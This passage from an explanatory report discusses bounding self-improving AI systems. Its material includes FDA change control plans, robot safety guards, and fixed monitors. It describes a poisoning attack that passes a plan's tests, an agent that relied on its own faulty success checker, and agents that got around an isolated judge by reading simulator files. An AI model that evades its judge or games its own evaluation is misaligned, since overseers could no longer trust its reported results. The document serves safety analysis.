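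The plan also does not cover a listed change if the company uses a method other than the planned one or misses a pass mark. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application, and this rule matters most for recursive systems. The plan specifies how the company retrains and tests the software, which are the jobs of an updater and an evaluator. If the software rewrote that procedure, it would be changing its own plan and would need a new authorisation.

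Companies often get approval for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. According to govinfo, the law allows only the version from before any changes under the plan to serve as that existing device. This prevents a series of slightly worse versions from gradually lowering the standard.

Reusing tests is as much of a problem here as for self-improving agents, and FDA researchers say that safe methods for doing so are still needed. They also list as an open question how continuously learning models can balance learning new things against keeping what already works.

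A plan also offers limited protection against an attacker who stays within it. Suppose the software must find 900 of the 1,000 cancers in a test set to pass, and it currently finds 960, including all 50 of a rare type. If an attacker poisons the retraining data so that the new version misses those 50, it still finds 910 and passes. Only a separate pass mark for the rare type would catch this, and the company would have to think of it when writing the plan.

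FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The law allows these plans for any type of device, but the general guidance, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), is a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for the coming year include final guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime and a first draft on generative AI. Rules for devices that use language models, which most resemble the repair agent, will therefore take some time.

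Regulators elsewhere are adopting similar approaches. In *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) recommends that plans be "focused and bounded" and that companies monitor the cumulative effect of their changes. Revising a plan will probably require a new authorisation, although some countries may allow minor revisions without one.

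### A robot that trusted a bad judge

All these methods are harder to apply to robots that improve themselves, because both the software and the physical machine change. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* and point out that an update can invalidate safeguards built for the earlier system.

Some robot controllers issue commands on a scale that depends on their training data. If a guard limits the grip command to 0.5, and a command of 1 means 20 newtons, the robot can squeeze with at most 10 newtons. If retraining changes the scale so that 1 means 30 newtons, the same guard allows 15 newtons. The guard's code is unchanged and its signature is still valid, but the guard no longer prevents the robot from crushing what it holds.

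In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents write control programs for robots and save useful code and notes in a library. In one experiment, the agents practised in simulation on tasks they had set themselves, without an outside judge. One agent saved a checker to decide whether an attempt had succeeded, and kept using it.

Luo and colleagues report that the checker marked 699 later attempts as successful and was wrong about 91% of them (roughly 636). That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two sibling runs without the checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%. The checker may not explain the whole gap, because this is a single simulated run and the sibling runs differ from each other by eight percentage points.

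A checker doesn't have to be wrong nearly every time for 91% of the attempts it passes to be failures. Suppose it recognises every real success but also passes half of all failures. If 50 of 100 attempts succeed, it passes 75, of which 25 (a third) are failures. If only 5 of 100 succeed, it passes about 52, and about 90% of those are failures. So a checker that seems tolerable on easy tasks can become nearly useless on hard ones, even if it hasn't changed. Approving the checker once, when the agent saved it, couldn't establish how it would do on tasks the agent hadn't invented yet.

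No attacker was involved in this case, but the agent had saved its own evaluator, so anyone who could influence what it saved could have influenced how it judged its later attempts.

Luo and colleagues note that rollback, the usual remedy for a bad update, restores only the state of the computer. It doesn't mend a crushed object or a bent gripper, and the old software may not work properly on the damaged machine. They therefore want limits set, before anyone accepts a new version, on what it can do during its trials. They also recommend recording which version of each component a safety check applied to, so that changing the component marks the check as out of date.

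Some robot systems already keep some safeguards fixed. In ENPIRE, people help build the safety, reset and verification services at the start, and the coding agents can use these services but not modify them. Luo and colleagues found no tests of whether such safeguards remain valid as a robot revises its own way of learning over several generations.

### Describing the permitted changes in advance

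All these methods assume that somebody can describe the permitted range of change before the system starts changing. They differ in what they describe:

| Method | Fixed at approval | Free to change | If the updater edits itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Safe states, the switch, the simple controller, facts about the machine | The complex controller | No effect, unless the edit affects something on the fixed list |
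| Adaptive flight control | The learning rule | The network's weights | The proof may no longer apply |
| Self-adaptive software | The list of possible settings | The choice among them | Settings may appear that nobody has analysed |
| Change control plan | The planned changes and their tests | The software, within the plan | The company needs a new authorisation |

A bounded self-modifying system could meet this assumption and still be recursive in the wider sense. The repair company could let its updater choose among three rules for selecting which past repairs to learn from, and adjust two settings that each have ten possible values. That makes 300 possible updaters, which is few enough to test them all.

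Testing the 300 updaters separately isn't quite enough, because the updater can change every night. After 30 nights there are 300³⁰ possible histories, and a poisoned skill from the first week may matter only in combination with a setting from the fourth. The company needs a property that every step preserves, whichever updater takes it. The condition for the vehicle works this way, since it guarantees a safe stop from wherever the vehicle is. For the agent, a suitable property is that only the installer can write to the skills folder.

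A strict plan prevents the agent from making improvements that nobody listed. It would have excluded two of the hyperagents' inventions, the performance tracker and persistent memory.

An open-ended system can use any program as its updater, a range of change that is easy to state but too wide to test or assess for risk. Simplex seems to avoid this problem because it restricts what the system does without restricting its code. A company could let an agent rewrite everything about itself and still enforce a spending limit or a list of permitted network addresses from outside. But the company can enforce only what a fixed monitor can measure, and that doesn't include whether the agent's repairs are secure.

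Even those limits depend on a complete list of the ways the agent can affect the world, and a later version may find one that isn't listed. Wang and colleagues kept their final judge in a separate container that the agents couldn't enter, but some agents got around this, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

The company could instead ask for a new approval whenever the updater leaves its permitted range. This works if such changes are rare. If a review takes 90 days and the updater rewrites itself every night, the version under review will be 90 updates old by the time the reviewers finish. The company would have to freeze the updater during each review, and the result would be a bounded system whose limits people extend about four times a year.
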